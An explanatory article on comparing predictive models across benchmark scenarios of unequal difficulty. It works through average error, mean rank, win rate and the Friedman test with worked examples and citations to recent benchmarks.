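# Comparing models across test scenarios of unequal difficulty: average error, mean rank and top-1 rate

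## Comparing models on many test scenarios

Researchers who compare predictive models usually run every model on a range of datasets or tasks, measure its error on each, and then try to determine which model is best overall. Ten models and a hundred tasks produce a thousand error values, too many for a reader to compare without a summary. The usual summaries are each model's average error, its average rank or the number of tasks on which it ranks first. The best model can differ depending on which summary is used, even though all three are calculated from the same errors.

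A model here is any procedure that turns an input into a prediction, such as a formula that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, a program that outlines tumours in a scan, or a language model that answers exam questions. A scenario is a test condition, dataset or task on which researchers evaluate every model. It consists of test cases, such as individual scans, questions or stretches of a time series, and each test case yields one result per model.

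Benchmark designers choose what counts as one scenario. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tests with rules for scoring them) of 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets. Each task specifies the dataset, how far ahead to forecast, the dates to forecast from and the error measure, so one dataset can supply more than one task. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six image models on 14 datasets and 12 kinds of task. Most of the datasets were used for several tasks, for a total of 106 scenarios.

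### Errors and the error table

An error metric is a rule that turns all of a model's predictions in one scenario into a single number. Two metrics are especially common. If a model misses the true value by e₁ on the first test case, by e₂ on the next and so on up to eₙ, its mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

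The MAE is the average size of the errors. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Suppose one model is off by 1, 1, 1 and 5 on four test cases, and another is off by 2.2 on all four. The first model has the lower MAE (2.0 against 2.2), but the second has the lower RMSE (2.2 against about 2.6). Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither metric is inherently better, because RMSE is the right choice when errors follow the normal bell curve and MAE is the right choice when they follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values.

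The tables here list errors, so lower is better. Many fields report scores where higher is better, such as accuracy. An accuracy of 90% would appear here as an error of 10%.

The results go in an error table with one row per model and one column per scenario. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, uses the same kind of table for k learning algorithms on N datasets, and requires only that each entry reliably estimate the algorithm's performance on that dataset. The entries are already averages to some extent. In *fev-bench*, for instance, one entry can be the mean over up to 20 successive forecasting periods.

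Here is a small error table with three models and five scenarios:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 60 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 50 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 55 |

Model A is the best of the three on four scenarios and the worst on the fifth. Which model is best overall?

### Why scenarios are unequal

Each model's error on S5 is between 20 and 60 times its error on any other scenario, and the table doesn't show why. S5 may use a different unit or be much harder to predict. The table also doesn't show whether S5 has a handful of test cases or thousands.

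Units are the easiest of these to overlook. MAE and RMSE are both in the unit of the quantity predicted, so switching from kilometres to metres multiplies every error by 1,000 even though the model hasn't changed. *Who is the Winning Algorithm* (Painsky, 2026) gives the case of two datasets with typical mean squared errors (RMSE before taking the square root) of about 0.1 and about 100. The dataset with the small errors would have little effect on a direct average of the two. The problem is worse in benchmarks that mix kinds of task, because the metric itself changes between tasks and the raw scores can't sensibly be added. Halady and colleagues measure depth estimation by RMSE, with values between roughly 1.5 and 4.3. For filling in missing parts of an image they use a signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better, and for dividing an image into regions they use an overlap score between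 0 and 1.

An average makes sense only if the errors are commensurable, that is, if a difference of one unit means the same in every scenario. A shared scale does not guarantee this. Classification error rates all run from 0 to 100%, yet Demšar quotes an earlier author who doubted that they are commensurable across domains. An improvement of one percentage point may be trivial in one domain and take years of work in another. Demšar accepts that averaging is easier to defend for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several institutions.

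In *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) compared ways of measuring error on 191 economic time series and treated difficulty as separate from scale. To remove the effect of scale, a forecaster can express each error as a percentage of the true value. But a series that barely moves over the forecast period is still easier to predict than one that jumps, so a 5% error might be poor on the first and excellent on the second. Controlling for difficulty takes a further step, such as dividing the error by that of a naive forecast that repeats the last known value. Armstrong and Collopy treat outliers as a third problem, because a series can show an enormous error simply because somebody recorded a figure wrongly, which could also have happened in S5.

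Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply the point about difficulty to machine learning in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Even when scores have a similar scale, some tasks are easier to improve on than others, and an average rewards progress on those tasks.

A scenario can be hard without separating good models from bad. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with a scientific simulator, breaks down the accuracy of five agents by scenario. The hardest scenarios were hard for every agent, so they did little to separate the agents. The scenarios that did separate them were easy for the strongest agents and hard for the middling ones. About four scenarios accounted for most of the gap between agents, and on three others all the agents scored nearly the same.

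The number of test cases also varies widely. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, surveyed 150 competitions comprising 549 tasks. The median task had 20 test cases, the smallest had one and the largest had 30,804. An entry in the error table is unreliable when it is based on few test cases. When Maier-Hein and colleagues redrew the test cases at random in the image-segmentation tasks of 2015, the winner under the most common metric was stable in only 21% of the tasks, and removing a single test case sometimes changed the winner.

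A pooled average, a model's error averaged over all scenarios, can weight every scenario equally or every test case equally. *Manekko* (2026), a paper on models for three-dimensional medical images, pools the individual scores from 15 datasets and averages them, so each dataset counts in proportion to its size. When *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* computes margins of error, it instead gives a scenario with one question the same weight as a scenario with 19, to keep the largest scenarios from dominating.

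Either weighting can skew the comparison. The sets that Halady and colleagues use range from 78 retinal scans to 6,000 photographs of birds, and an average over test cases from just those two would be almost 99% birds. Weighting the sets equally prevents this but lets one noisy answer count for as much as nineteen.

### Average first or rank first

There are two ways to rank models from an error table. One can average each model's errors across the scenarios and rank the models by those averages, or rank the models within each scenario, from lowest error to highest, and average each model's ranks. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, call these "aggregate-then-rank" and "rank-then-aggregate". They use the terms for test cases within a single task, but the same choice comes up between scenarios.

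Zhang and Hardt borrow two terms from voting theory, treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. A cardinal summary uses the scores themselves, while an ordinal summary uses only the order of the models on each task. For S5 in the table above, a cardinal summary uses the errors 60, 50 and 55, and an ordinal summary uses only the order from best to worst, which is B, C, A. Averaging ranks is one of several ordinal methods. HELM, a well-known benchmark for language models, uses another, comparing any two models by how often one places above the other. BigBench, a large collection of language tasks, is cardinal and ranks models by average accuracy.

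Ranking the models within each scenario before averaging also removes the unit of error and any effect of the number of test cases. Wiesenfarth and colleagues note that each task contributes equally to an average of ranks unless the organisers assign weights. Averaging the errors themselves also counts each scenario once, but scenarios with large errors can affect the average much more than those with small ones.

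Fields differ in how they combine results, and their habits have changed over time. Demšar reviewed papers from a leading machine-learning conference from 1999 to 2003 and found that at most 10% of the relevant papers in any year averaged results over datasets. Demšar took this as a sign that researchers considered such averages meaningless. If so, opinion has since changed, because many of the benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt examine average over datasets. In biomedical imaging, Maier-Hein and colleagues found that, among tasks that ranked by a single metric, 76% averaged the metric over test cases before ranking, while 1% ranked on each test case first. Those figures concern test cases within one task, though, where the unit at least stays the same.

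In practice, it sometimes matters very little whether models are ordered by average rank or by average score. *ScoringBench* (2026), which evaluates models for tabular data, computes both averages, and the two orderings have a mean correlation of about 0.97. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) also reports similar results whether it averages ranks or accuracies.

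This is less reassuring than it looks. *ScoringBench* standardises the scores within each dataset before averaging them, which removes most of the difference in scale, and accuracies can only range from 0 to 100%. Raw errors like those in the table above are not limited in either way. Even within single tasks, Maier-Hein and colleagues found cases where changing the aggregation method changed almost every team's rank.

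### What "best overall" can mean

Wiesenfarth and colleagues suggest that if a competition separates the algorithms well, any ranking method that reflects the competition's goal should give the same ranking. This agreement depends on the methods reflecting the same goal. Demšar similarly says that researchers should choose a statistical test by what they intend to measure, because different tests measure different aspects of the difference between two models. People who ask for the best model may also mean different things by "best".

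- Which model has the lowest total error? Anyone who pays for each unit of error will want to know this. Armstrong and Collopy's example is inventory control, where losses depend on the dollars tied up in extra stock or lost in missed sales, and percentages are beside the point.

- Which model is usually better? Shchur and colleagues turn this into a probability: the chance that a model has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, reports an average rank for much the same reason. It treats the rank as a measure of consistency across tasks, and sets beside it a separate score for the size of the improvement.

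- Which model is most often best? Painsky has in mind a practitioner who must pick one algorithm for deployment and wants the one most likely to win on the next dataset. This is easy to confuse with being usually better. Painsky imagines three algorithms on five datasets. One of them finishes first once and second four times, while another finishes first twice and third three times. Which is the better algorithm?

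- Which model never fails badly? An average can hide the answer, since, as Demšar observes, excellent performance on one dataset can make up for poor performance overall. *MARS* (2026), which proposes a way of ranking that takes account of the size of differences, includes a constructed example called "the Survivor": a method that stays competitive in edge cases where its two rivals do not. A model can meet that standard without coming first anywhere.

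## Why a few hard scenarios can decide an average error

Model A has the lowest error on four of the five scenarios in the table above, yet it has the highest average error of the three models:

- A: (1.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 60) / 5 = 13.2
- B: (1.2 + 1.3 + 2.4 + 2.5 + 50) / 5 = 11.48
- C: (1.5 + 1.1 + 2.1 + 2.2 + 55) / 5 = 12.38

B comes first, then C, then A, which is exactly their order on S5. Someone who threw away the other four scenarios would have ranked the models the same way. (Averaging ranks instead of errors would put A first.)

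### Splitting the gap between two models

The difference between two models' averages is the average of their differences on each scenario. To find out where B's lead over A comes from, one can therefore subtract B's row of the error table from A's:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's error minus B's | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +10 | +8.6 |
| A's squared error minus B's | −0.44 | −0.69 | −1.76 | −2.25 | +1,100 | +1,094.86 |

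A's errors add up to 66 and B's to 57.4, a gap of 8.6. S5 contributes +10 to that gap and the other four scenarios together contribute −1.4. A could have done worse than B on S5 and still had the lowest average, but only if its error there had been below 51.4.

The two models' errors differ by about the same percentage on every scenario. A's error is 17 to 23% lower than B's on each of the first four scenarios, and B's is 17% lower than A's on S5. S5 outweighs the other four in the average error because 17% of 60 is much larger than 20% of 2.5.

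Squaring the errors gives S5 even more influence. If the entries in the table are root mean squared errors and every scenario has the same number of test cases, the pooled error is the square root of the mean of the squared entries, which is 26.9 for A, 22.4 for B and 24.6 for C. The order is the same as before, but the other scenarios now hardly matter. S5 accounts for 91% of A's total error and 99.7% of its total squared error. Squaring also increases B's advantage on S5 from about seven times A's combined advantage on the other scenarios to more than 200 times.

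The same thing happens on real benchmarks. In *Position*, Oh (2026) compared 14 forecasting models on 72 datasets, once by mean absolute error and once by mean squared error. For each of the 91 pairs of models, Oh counted the datasets on which the model with the better average beat the other. In the typical pair, it won on 64% of the datasets by absolute error but only 54% by squared error, so knowing which model had the better average squared error was little help in predicting which was better on a given dataset.

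The choice of metric can also change the winner within a single test. In *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark with 232,200 evaluation instances, the model with the lowest absolute error also had the lowest squared error in only 54.4% of instances. The overall order changed much less, with the same model first and the same three last under both metrics. But *QuitoBench* based that order on average ranks, so instances with large errors counted no more than others.

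### High errors and large differences

When models are ranked by average absolute error, a scenario affects their order through the spread between their errors, in the table's units, and not through how high those errors are. Adding 1,000 to every model's error on S5 would give A 1,060, B 1,050 and C 1,055. Each average would rise by 200, and B would still lead A by 1.72. If all three models had an error of exactly 1,000 on S5, the scenario wouldn't affect their order, and A would win based on the other four scenarios.

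With squared errors, the level matters too. The difference between two squares is

x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y)

so the same gap counts for more when both errors are large. A's deficit of 10 on S5 counts as 10 × 110 = 1,100 in the original table. After adding 1,000 to both errors it counts as 10 × 2,110 = 21,100.

Under squared error, the size of the errors on a hard scenario can change which model wins. If A's error on S5 is 1 larger than B's, A has the lower average absolute error however large those two errors are, because its errors on the other scenarios total 1.4 less than B's. Under squared error, if A's and B's errors on S5 are 3 and 2, A wins narrowly, with a total of 19 against 19.14. If they are 60 and 59, B wins, with a total of about 3,496 against 3,610.

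Scenarios with high errors often, but not always, have large differences between models. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) estimates from the data alone how low a forecaster's squared error could get, assuming a simple linear method. Across a varied group of forecasting models, this estimate typically correlated at 0.8 or more with the models' actual errors. The size of an error therefore depends largely on the data. If the models differ by similar percentages on every scenario, as A and B do, the hardest scenarios will have the largest absolute gaps.

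How many scenarios does such an average really draw on? As an illustration, suppose the gaps between two models grow in proportion to difficulty and are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective size of a sample whose members have unequal weights w:

effective number = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

With the five gaps as weights, the effective number of scenarios is 56² / 2,510, or about 1.25. Under squared error, the gaps would grow with the square of the difficulty, so the weights would be 1, 1, 4, 4 and 2,500 and the effective number would be about 1.01. Five scenarios would then provide about as much information about how the two models rank as one scenario. The exact figures are only illustrative, since they depend entirely on the gaps chosen for the example.

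### Weighting by scenario or by test case

All the averages so far count each scenario once. An average over test cases can give a different result, because a scenario's influence then depends on the gap multiplied by its number of test cases.

Suppose S1 to S4 have 100 test cases each and the entries are mean absolute errors. Over those 400 cases, A's total error is 140 lower than B's. On S5, A's error is 10 higher per case, so the two models break even if S5 has 14 test cases. With 10 cases, A has the better average (2.93 against 3.02), and with 1,000 cases, B is far ahead (36.2 against 43.3). Weighting by test case can therefore remove the dominance of a hard scenario or make it much worse, depending on how many cases the scenario has, not how difficult it is.

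The right weighting depends on what the average should represent. If the mix of test cases matches the mix a user will meet, weighting by test case gives the error that user should expect. If the number of test cases in each scenario only reflects which data were easy to collect, there is little reason to weight by it. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), a paper on testing optimisation software, gives every combination of problem type and problem size the same weight. It presents this choice as suited only to its own experiments, and says researchers should state their weighting rule before anyone interprets a ranking.

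Whether questions or scenarios are weighted equally sometimes makes little difference. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, where scenarios have between 1 and 19 questions, GPT-5.2 scores 54.0% if every question counts equally and 51.0% if every scenario does. The change is smaller for the other agents with both figures.

### The case against averaging over datasets

In the best-known argument against averages of this kind, Demšar reasons that if the results on different datasets are not comparable, their average is meaningless. The argument also relies on the doubt, mentioned earlier, about whether error rates from different domains can be compared. That doubt comes from *MultiBoosting* (Webb, 2000), a paper on combining classifiers, which only calls the matter debatable, so the argument can support only a tentative conclusion.

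The premise is much harder to dispute when quantities are in different units. Suppose the errors on S5 are in millimetres. Converting them to centimetres makes them 6.0, 5.0 and 5.5, and the averages become 2.40 for A and 2.48 for both B and C. A goes from last to first although no model's predictions have changed, so the comparison depends partly on the unit. *What are the best systems?* (2022) describes a larger version of this test, in which multiplying the scores on one task by a growing factor increasingly scrambled the order by average score but did not change an order based on ranks.

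Demšar's other objections to averaging would hold even if every error were in the same unit. Averages are sensitive to outliers. They also let one excellent result make up for poor ones, or one total failure outweigh fair results almost everywhere else. These properties are flaws only under some assumption about what people want. Demšar assumes that we "probably prefer classifiers that behave well on as many problems as possible", and concludes that averaging over datasets is inappropriate.

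That last premise is a preference, and Demšar concedes that researchers may sometimes want such compensation. Someone who answers the objection about units therefore still has to explain why a large loss in one scenario should cancel several small gains in others.

Demšar's appeal to practice adds little to the case against averaging. Only about 5% of the 174 conference papers averaged over datasets, but about half or more, depending on the year, had no statistical procedure for comparing models overall, and researchers who don't make that comparison have no reason to average.

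### When the average is the right summary

One reply to Demšar is that some errors share a unit and their costs add up. Suppose the five scenarios are regions of an electricity grid, the errors are in megawatt-hours, and the grid operator pays €100 for each megawatt-hour of error. For one forecast in each region, A's errors cost €6,600 in total and B's cost €5,740. A was closer in four of the five regions, so an operator who chose the model that does best in the most regions would choose A and pay €860 more.

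Errors in different regions can be compared directly here, since a megawatt-hour costs the same everywhere. The operator also needs a measure that lets low error in one region compensate for high error in another, because money saved in one can pay for errors in the other. The large error on S5 means a large bill, so the operator should check the figure for recording mistakes but should not give it less weight simply for being large.

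The reply holds only if cost rises in proportion to the error. If an error twice as large costs four times as much, the operator should average squared errors, and S5's 99.7% share is justified. If any error above 40 causes the same blackout, errors of 50 and 60 are equally bad, B's lead on S5 has no value, and A is the better choice. The average of absolute errors is wrong here even though every entry has the same unit. The reply also requires the scenarios to occur in roughly the proportions the average assumes. If the other four are equally common and S5 makes up less than about 3.4% of the forecasts, A has the lower expected cost.

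Oh considers a more modest defence of averages, that a busy engineer needs only a decent model and can usually find one by comparing averages. Oh accepts this, but denies that a better average justifies calling a model "state of the art", since readers take that phrase to mean that the model wins on most tasks and by a meaningful margin. This objection seems right, but it applies to how people describe averages and not to the averages themselves.

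### Is this a bias?

Hard scenarios can decide which model has the lower average error without making the average biased in the statistical sense. An estimate is biased if it is systematically too high or too low. In the running example, the average is accurate for the five scenarios tested, since B's mean error over them is 1.72 lower than A's. If the scenarios are a random sample from the ones a user cares about, the average is also an unbiased estimate of the mean error over all of them, however unequal they are in difficulty.

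B has a lower mean error than A but beats it on only one scenario in five. A reader who sees only the mean errors will probably not guess this, because it is easy to mistake "lower mean error" for "usually better".

A hard scenario makes the average less precise, though. The usual check is a t-test, which divides the mean gap between two models by its standard error, a measure of how much that mean would vary from one sample of scenarios to another. For A and B, the mean gap is 1.72 and the standard error is 2.07, a ratio of 0.83. With five scenarios, the ratio would have to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. These results are therefore not good evidence that B would also have the lower average on five new scenarios.

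A bigger lead on S5 wouldn't help B either. If the lead grew from 10 to 10,000, the ratio would rise only to about 1, because one very large gap raises the standard error as fast as the mean. Demšar lists this among the weaknesses of the t-test, because outliers make it less able to detect a real difference. But the result is also informative, because when one scenario supplies nearly the whole gap, the benchmark amounts to about one test of the difference between the models for the purpose of generalising.

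Benchmark designers mostly use the datasets they can get, so it is generous to assume that scenarios are sampled at random. If they include too many hard scenarios of one type, the average error will be a biased estimate of performance in use. Mean rank over the same scenarios would have the same problem.

### Evidence from recent benchmarks

*What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an average error comes from cases that are hard for most models. It tested 11 models that estimate the distance to every point in a photograph, using 4,406 images from seven datasets. The main score for an image is the share of its pixels where the estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one, and a model fails the image if that share is under half. The hard images are the 387 that at least six of the 11 models failed. With the datasets weighted equally,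 they make up 7.3% of the data but account for 38 to 46% of the error of the six best models.

That figure is partly circular, since Jiang and colleagues selected the images based on these models' failures. They therefore repeated the analysis, choosing the hard images for each model only from the failures of unrelated models. The share was still 34 to 40%. The same number of images drawn at random from the same datasets accounted for 14 to 18%.

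Under the main score, the hard images had little effect on which model came first. Removing them cut the error of the six best models by 29 to 42%, but only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. The score can't fall below zero on any image, and most models scored close to zero on the hard ones, so their errors were high but differed little.

Jiang and colleagues got a very different result when they used an error measure with no upper limit, the average error as a percentage of the true distance. Removing the same images changed the rank of nine of the 11 models. MA-DepthMap fell from first to seventh, and MoGe-2 rose from fifth to first.

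MA-DepthMap came first because it gets most of the images right that the other models get wrong. Many of the hard images show an empty table, with no object whose size would reveal how far away things are, and most models overestimate the distances in them. MA-DepthMap is the only model that tends to underestimate distances in that dataset. Jiang and colleagues warn that this does not show it can work out the distance from the picture. It may simply have a bias that happens to suit these images, in which case luck greatly improved its result on the unbounded average.

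Even when the score is limited, one dataset can dominate the average. Another model, Metric3D-v2, averages 0.739 over the seven datasets and ranks ninth. On one of them it scores 0.02, because it misjudges the scale of almost every image by a similar factor. Over the other six it averages 0.859, close to MA-DepthMap's 0.865. Whether ninth place is fair depends on whether a user will take pictures like those in the seventh dataset.

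*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* offers less dramatic evidence, but two of its scenarios illustrate the earlier point that the hardest ones did little to separate the agents. In one, the five agents got 44% of the questions wrong on average, but all scored between 50% and 70%. In another, they got only 16% wrong on average, but four scored 90% or more while GPT-5.1 scored 30%.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 more questions correctly than GPT-5.1, and 24 of those came from four of the 21 scenarios. These four scenarios contain about a quarter of the questions and account for 39% of the gap. That is a disproportionate share, but well short of the paper's claim that about four scenarios account for most of the gap. Between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same four account for 16 of 62, or 26%, which is about their share of the questions. Accuracy limits how much any scenario can dominate, because a scenario with ten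 questions can change the total by at most ten.

When two models are close, a single ten-question scenario can decide which one ranks higher. In the same table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.6 by two questions out of 200. Leaving out one scenario, where Sonnet answered all ten questions correctly and Opus answered six, puts Opus ahead by two. Rerunning the agents could easily produce a change of that size too, so it is reasonable to treat the two as tied.

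Oh's survey of ten leaderboards suggests that this is common among leading models. Depending on the leaderboard, removing at most a fifth of the datasets could reverse the order of 32 to 75% of pairs. This is a harsh test, because Oh looked for the smallest set of datasets whose removal would reverse the order, and the top models on a leaderboard are often nearly equal. Two evenly matched models would fail it even if every dataset had the same influence. Using more datasets did not obviously help. On a language benchmark with 57 subjects, Oh found about as many fragile comparisons with all 57 as with seven.

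There is also evidence that average scores usually rank models in much the same order as other methods do. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared the ranking of image models by average accuracy with rankings by several alternatives, including average rank. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, was always above 0.87. At 0.87, two rankings disagree on about one pair in 15.

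Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, tested whether an overall average helps people choose a forecasting model for data they haven't seen. They picked the three models with the best average error on some datasets, then checked whether the best model for particular kinds of series in other datasets was among them. It was in 138 of 211 cases. Choosing by scores designed for each kind of series, such as series with a strong trend, succeeded in 140 or 145 cases, depending on the score. The plain average did almost as well, but it had an advantage over the average in the running example because Zhang and colleagues had already put every error on a common scale by comparing it with that of a naive forecast.

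## Ranking models within each scenario and averaging the ranks

In the running example, A has the worst average error but the best average rank.

### Calculating a mean rank

A model's scenario-wise rank is its place among the compared models on one scenario, with 1 for the lowest error. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations*, give the usual formula:

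rank = 1 + (number of models with a lower error) + ½ × (number of other models with the same error)

The last term gives tied models the average of the places they share. If two of three models tie for the lowest error, each has rank 1.5 and the third has rank 3. (Other tie rules exist, and they can change the result.) The mean rank is the average of a model's ranks over all scenarios:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Mean rank |
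|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

The order is now A, C, B, the reverse of the order by pooled average. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method on a larger scale. It ranks models for tabular data on each of 160 classification and 81 regression datasets, then averages the ranks with equal weight for every dataset.

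### Why no single scenario can dominate

Ranks depend only on the order of the errors within a scenario. They stay the same under any rescaling that preserves this order, such as multiplying every error by 1,000 or taking logarithms, even if each scenario is rescaled differently. Converting S5 from millimetres to centimetres moved A from last place to first in the pooled average, but it doesn't change the table of ranks. Researchers can also combine scenarios that use different metrics, as long as they know whether high or low values are better in each one.

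Switching to another metric within a scenario, however, can change the order of the models. In *TabReliBench*, LimiX-2 has the best mean rank of the classification models for accuracy, but TabPFNv3.5 has the best for the Brier score, which also accounts for the probabilities a model assigns to its answers.

Ranks also limit how much one scenario can matter. With M models, every rank lies between 1 and M, so a change in the errors on one of N scenarios can move a model's mean rank by at most

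(M − 1) / N

In the running example, one scenario can change a model's mean rank by at most 2/5, or 0.4. A is already last on S5, so an error of 60 million there would give it the same mean rank as an error of 60. The same limit applies to removing a scenario. Without S5, A's mean rank falls by the full 0.4, to 1.0, and the order of the three models stays the same.

The limit applies to each scenario separately, so ten near-copies of one dataset can have ten times the influence. Ranks are insensitive to huge errors, but they can change substantially when an error changes only slightly. If C's error on S3 fell from 2.1 to 1.9, its average error would fall by only 0.04, but C would overtake A on that scenario, and A's lead over C in mean rank would shrink from 0.8 to 0.4.

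Averaging ranks can make a leaderboard harder to rig than averaging scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks on which a developer would have to train each model to put it first overall, assuming that training on a task raises the model's score there to 100%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 language models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which orders models the same way as the mean rank when there are no ties. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the medians were 16 and 44.5.

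Since these scores can't exceed 100%, no task could dominate the average the way S5 does. Averages are still easier to rig than mean ranks, because they count the size of a lead. On a task where the leading model scores 60%, a cheating model with a perfect score finishes 40 points ahead, which can make up for small deficits on several other tasks. If the leader would otherwise have come first on that task, the cheating model finishes only one place ahead in the ranks, and it may be hundreds of places behind on the tasks it didn't train on.

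The medians describe typical models, most of which start far from the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, fewer than 1% of the models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under either rule.

### Mean win rate and the Borda count

The mean win rate, a model's chance of beating a random rival on a random scenario with a tie counting half, contains the same information as the mean rank. Suppose that on one scenario b models have a lower error than a given model, t have the same error and w have a higher one. Together these are all the other models, so b + t + w = M − 1. The model's share of wins is

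(w + t/2) / (M − 1)

Replacing w by M − 1 − b − t turns the numerator into M − (1 + b + t/2), and the part in brackets is the model's rank. Averaging over scenarios then gives the identity that Shchur and colleagues derive for *fev-bench*:

mean win rate = (M − mean rank) / (M − 1)

In the running example, the win rate is 0.8 for A, 0.4 for C and 0.3 for B. Counting wins gives the same result. A is compared with two other models on each of five scenarios and wins eight of the ten comparisons. The win rate is easier to interpret than the mean rank when the number of models varies. A mean rank of 2.7 is excellent among 21 models, where it corresponds to a win rate of about 0.92, but poor among three, where the win rate is 0.15.

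The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, gives a model M − rank points on each scenario, so first place earns M − 1 points and last place earns none. A model's total over N scenarios is N × (M − mean rank). A has 8 points, C has 4 and B has 3. As long as M and N are the same for every model, a lower mean rank always means more points, so the Borda count and mean rank give the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes HELM's mean win rate as a Borda count.

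Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which are borrowed from chess. They come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and makes its chance of beating another depend on the difference between their strengths. Shchur and colleagues prove that if every model has run on every scenario, the best-fitting strengths put the models in the same order as their mean win rates. In that case, a leaderboard's columns for mean rank, win rate and Elo score all give the same ranking, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

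### Reading a mean rank

The ranks on a scenario always add up to M(M + 1)/2, even with ties. The models' mean ranks therefore average (M + 1)/2, which is also each model's expected mean rank if the models don't differ. This value is 2 for three models and 11 for 21 models.

A model with a mean rank at the midpoint may rank in the middle on every scenario, or high on some and low on others. Among three models, one that always comes second has a mean rank of 2.0, and so does one that comes first on half the scenarios and third on the other half. Someone who can try the models on their own data before choosing might well shortlist the less consistent model, while someone who can't might prefer the one that always comes second.

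In Painsky's example, the algorithm with one first place and four second places has a mean rank of 1.8, and the one with two first places and three third places has 2.2, so the steadier algorithm is better by this measure. This result depends on treating all steps between places as equal, so that moving from third to second is worth as much as moving from second to first. Anyone who cares only about first places will prefer the other algorithm.

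It also helps to report how much a model's rank varies. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate a range that should contain, with a chosen probability, a model's rank on a new dataset. They applied the method to 44 models on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data. Two of the best models, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical ranges, but RealMLP's rank was clear on some datasets and very uncertain on others, while CatBoost's was uncertain on most. Testing on more datasets would make a model's mean rank more precise but wouldn't necessarily narrow this range, which partly reflects real variation between datasets.

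### Testing whether mean ranks differ

Models that are equally good will still have different mean ranks by chance. Demšar shows how to test for this with four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. The untuned version fixes m (the minimum number of training examples in a leaf of the tree) at 0 and cf (which controls how heavily the program prunes the tree) at 0.25. The others tune m, cf or both. The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. The ranks on 14 datasets are:

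| Dataset | Untuned | m tuned | cf tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cmc | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ionosphere | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Iris | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Liver disorders | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lymphography | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
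| Primary tumor | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rheum | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean rank | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

The two leading versions are separated by half a place on one dataset, since their ranks add up to 27.5 and 28. Even that depends on tiny differences. On the voting data, the versions with cf tuned and with both tuned have the same AUC to three decimals, 0.975, but ranks 2 and 3, presumably because Demšar ranked the unrounded values. Counting this as a tie would double the lead. (Averaging the AUC values gives the same order of the four versions as averaging the ranks.)

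Demšar first applies the Friedman test, which the economist Milton Friedman published in 1937. It starts from the assumption that the four versions are equivalent, so that their mean ranks should all be close to the midpoint of 2.5. The test statistic measures how far they are from it:

χ² = 12N / (M(M + 1)) × [sum over models of (mean rank − (M + 1)/2)²]

With N = 14 and M = 4, the first factor is 8.4. The four mean ranks differ from 2.5 by 0.643, −0.500, 0.393 and −0.536, and the squares of these differences add up to about 1.105, so the statistic is 9.28. If the versions had ranked in the same order on all 14 datasets, the statistic would have been 42.

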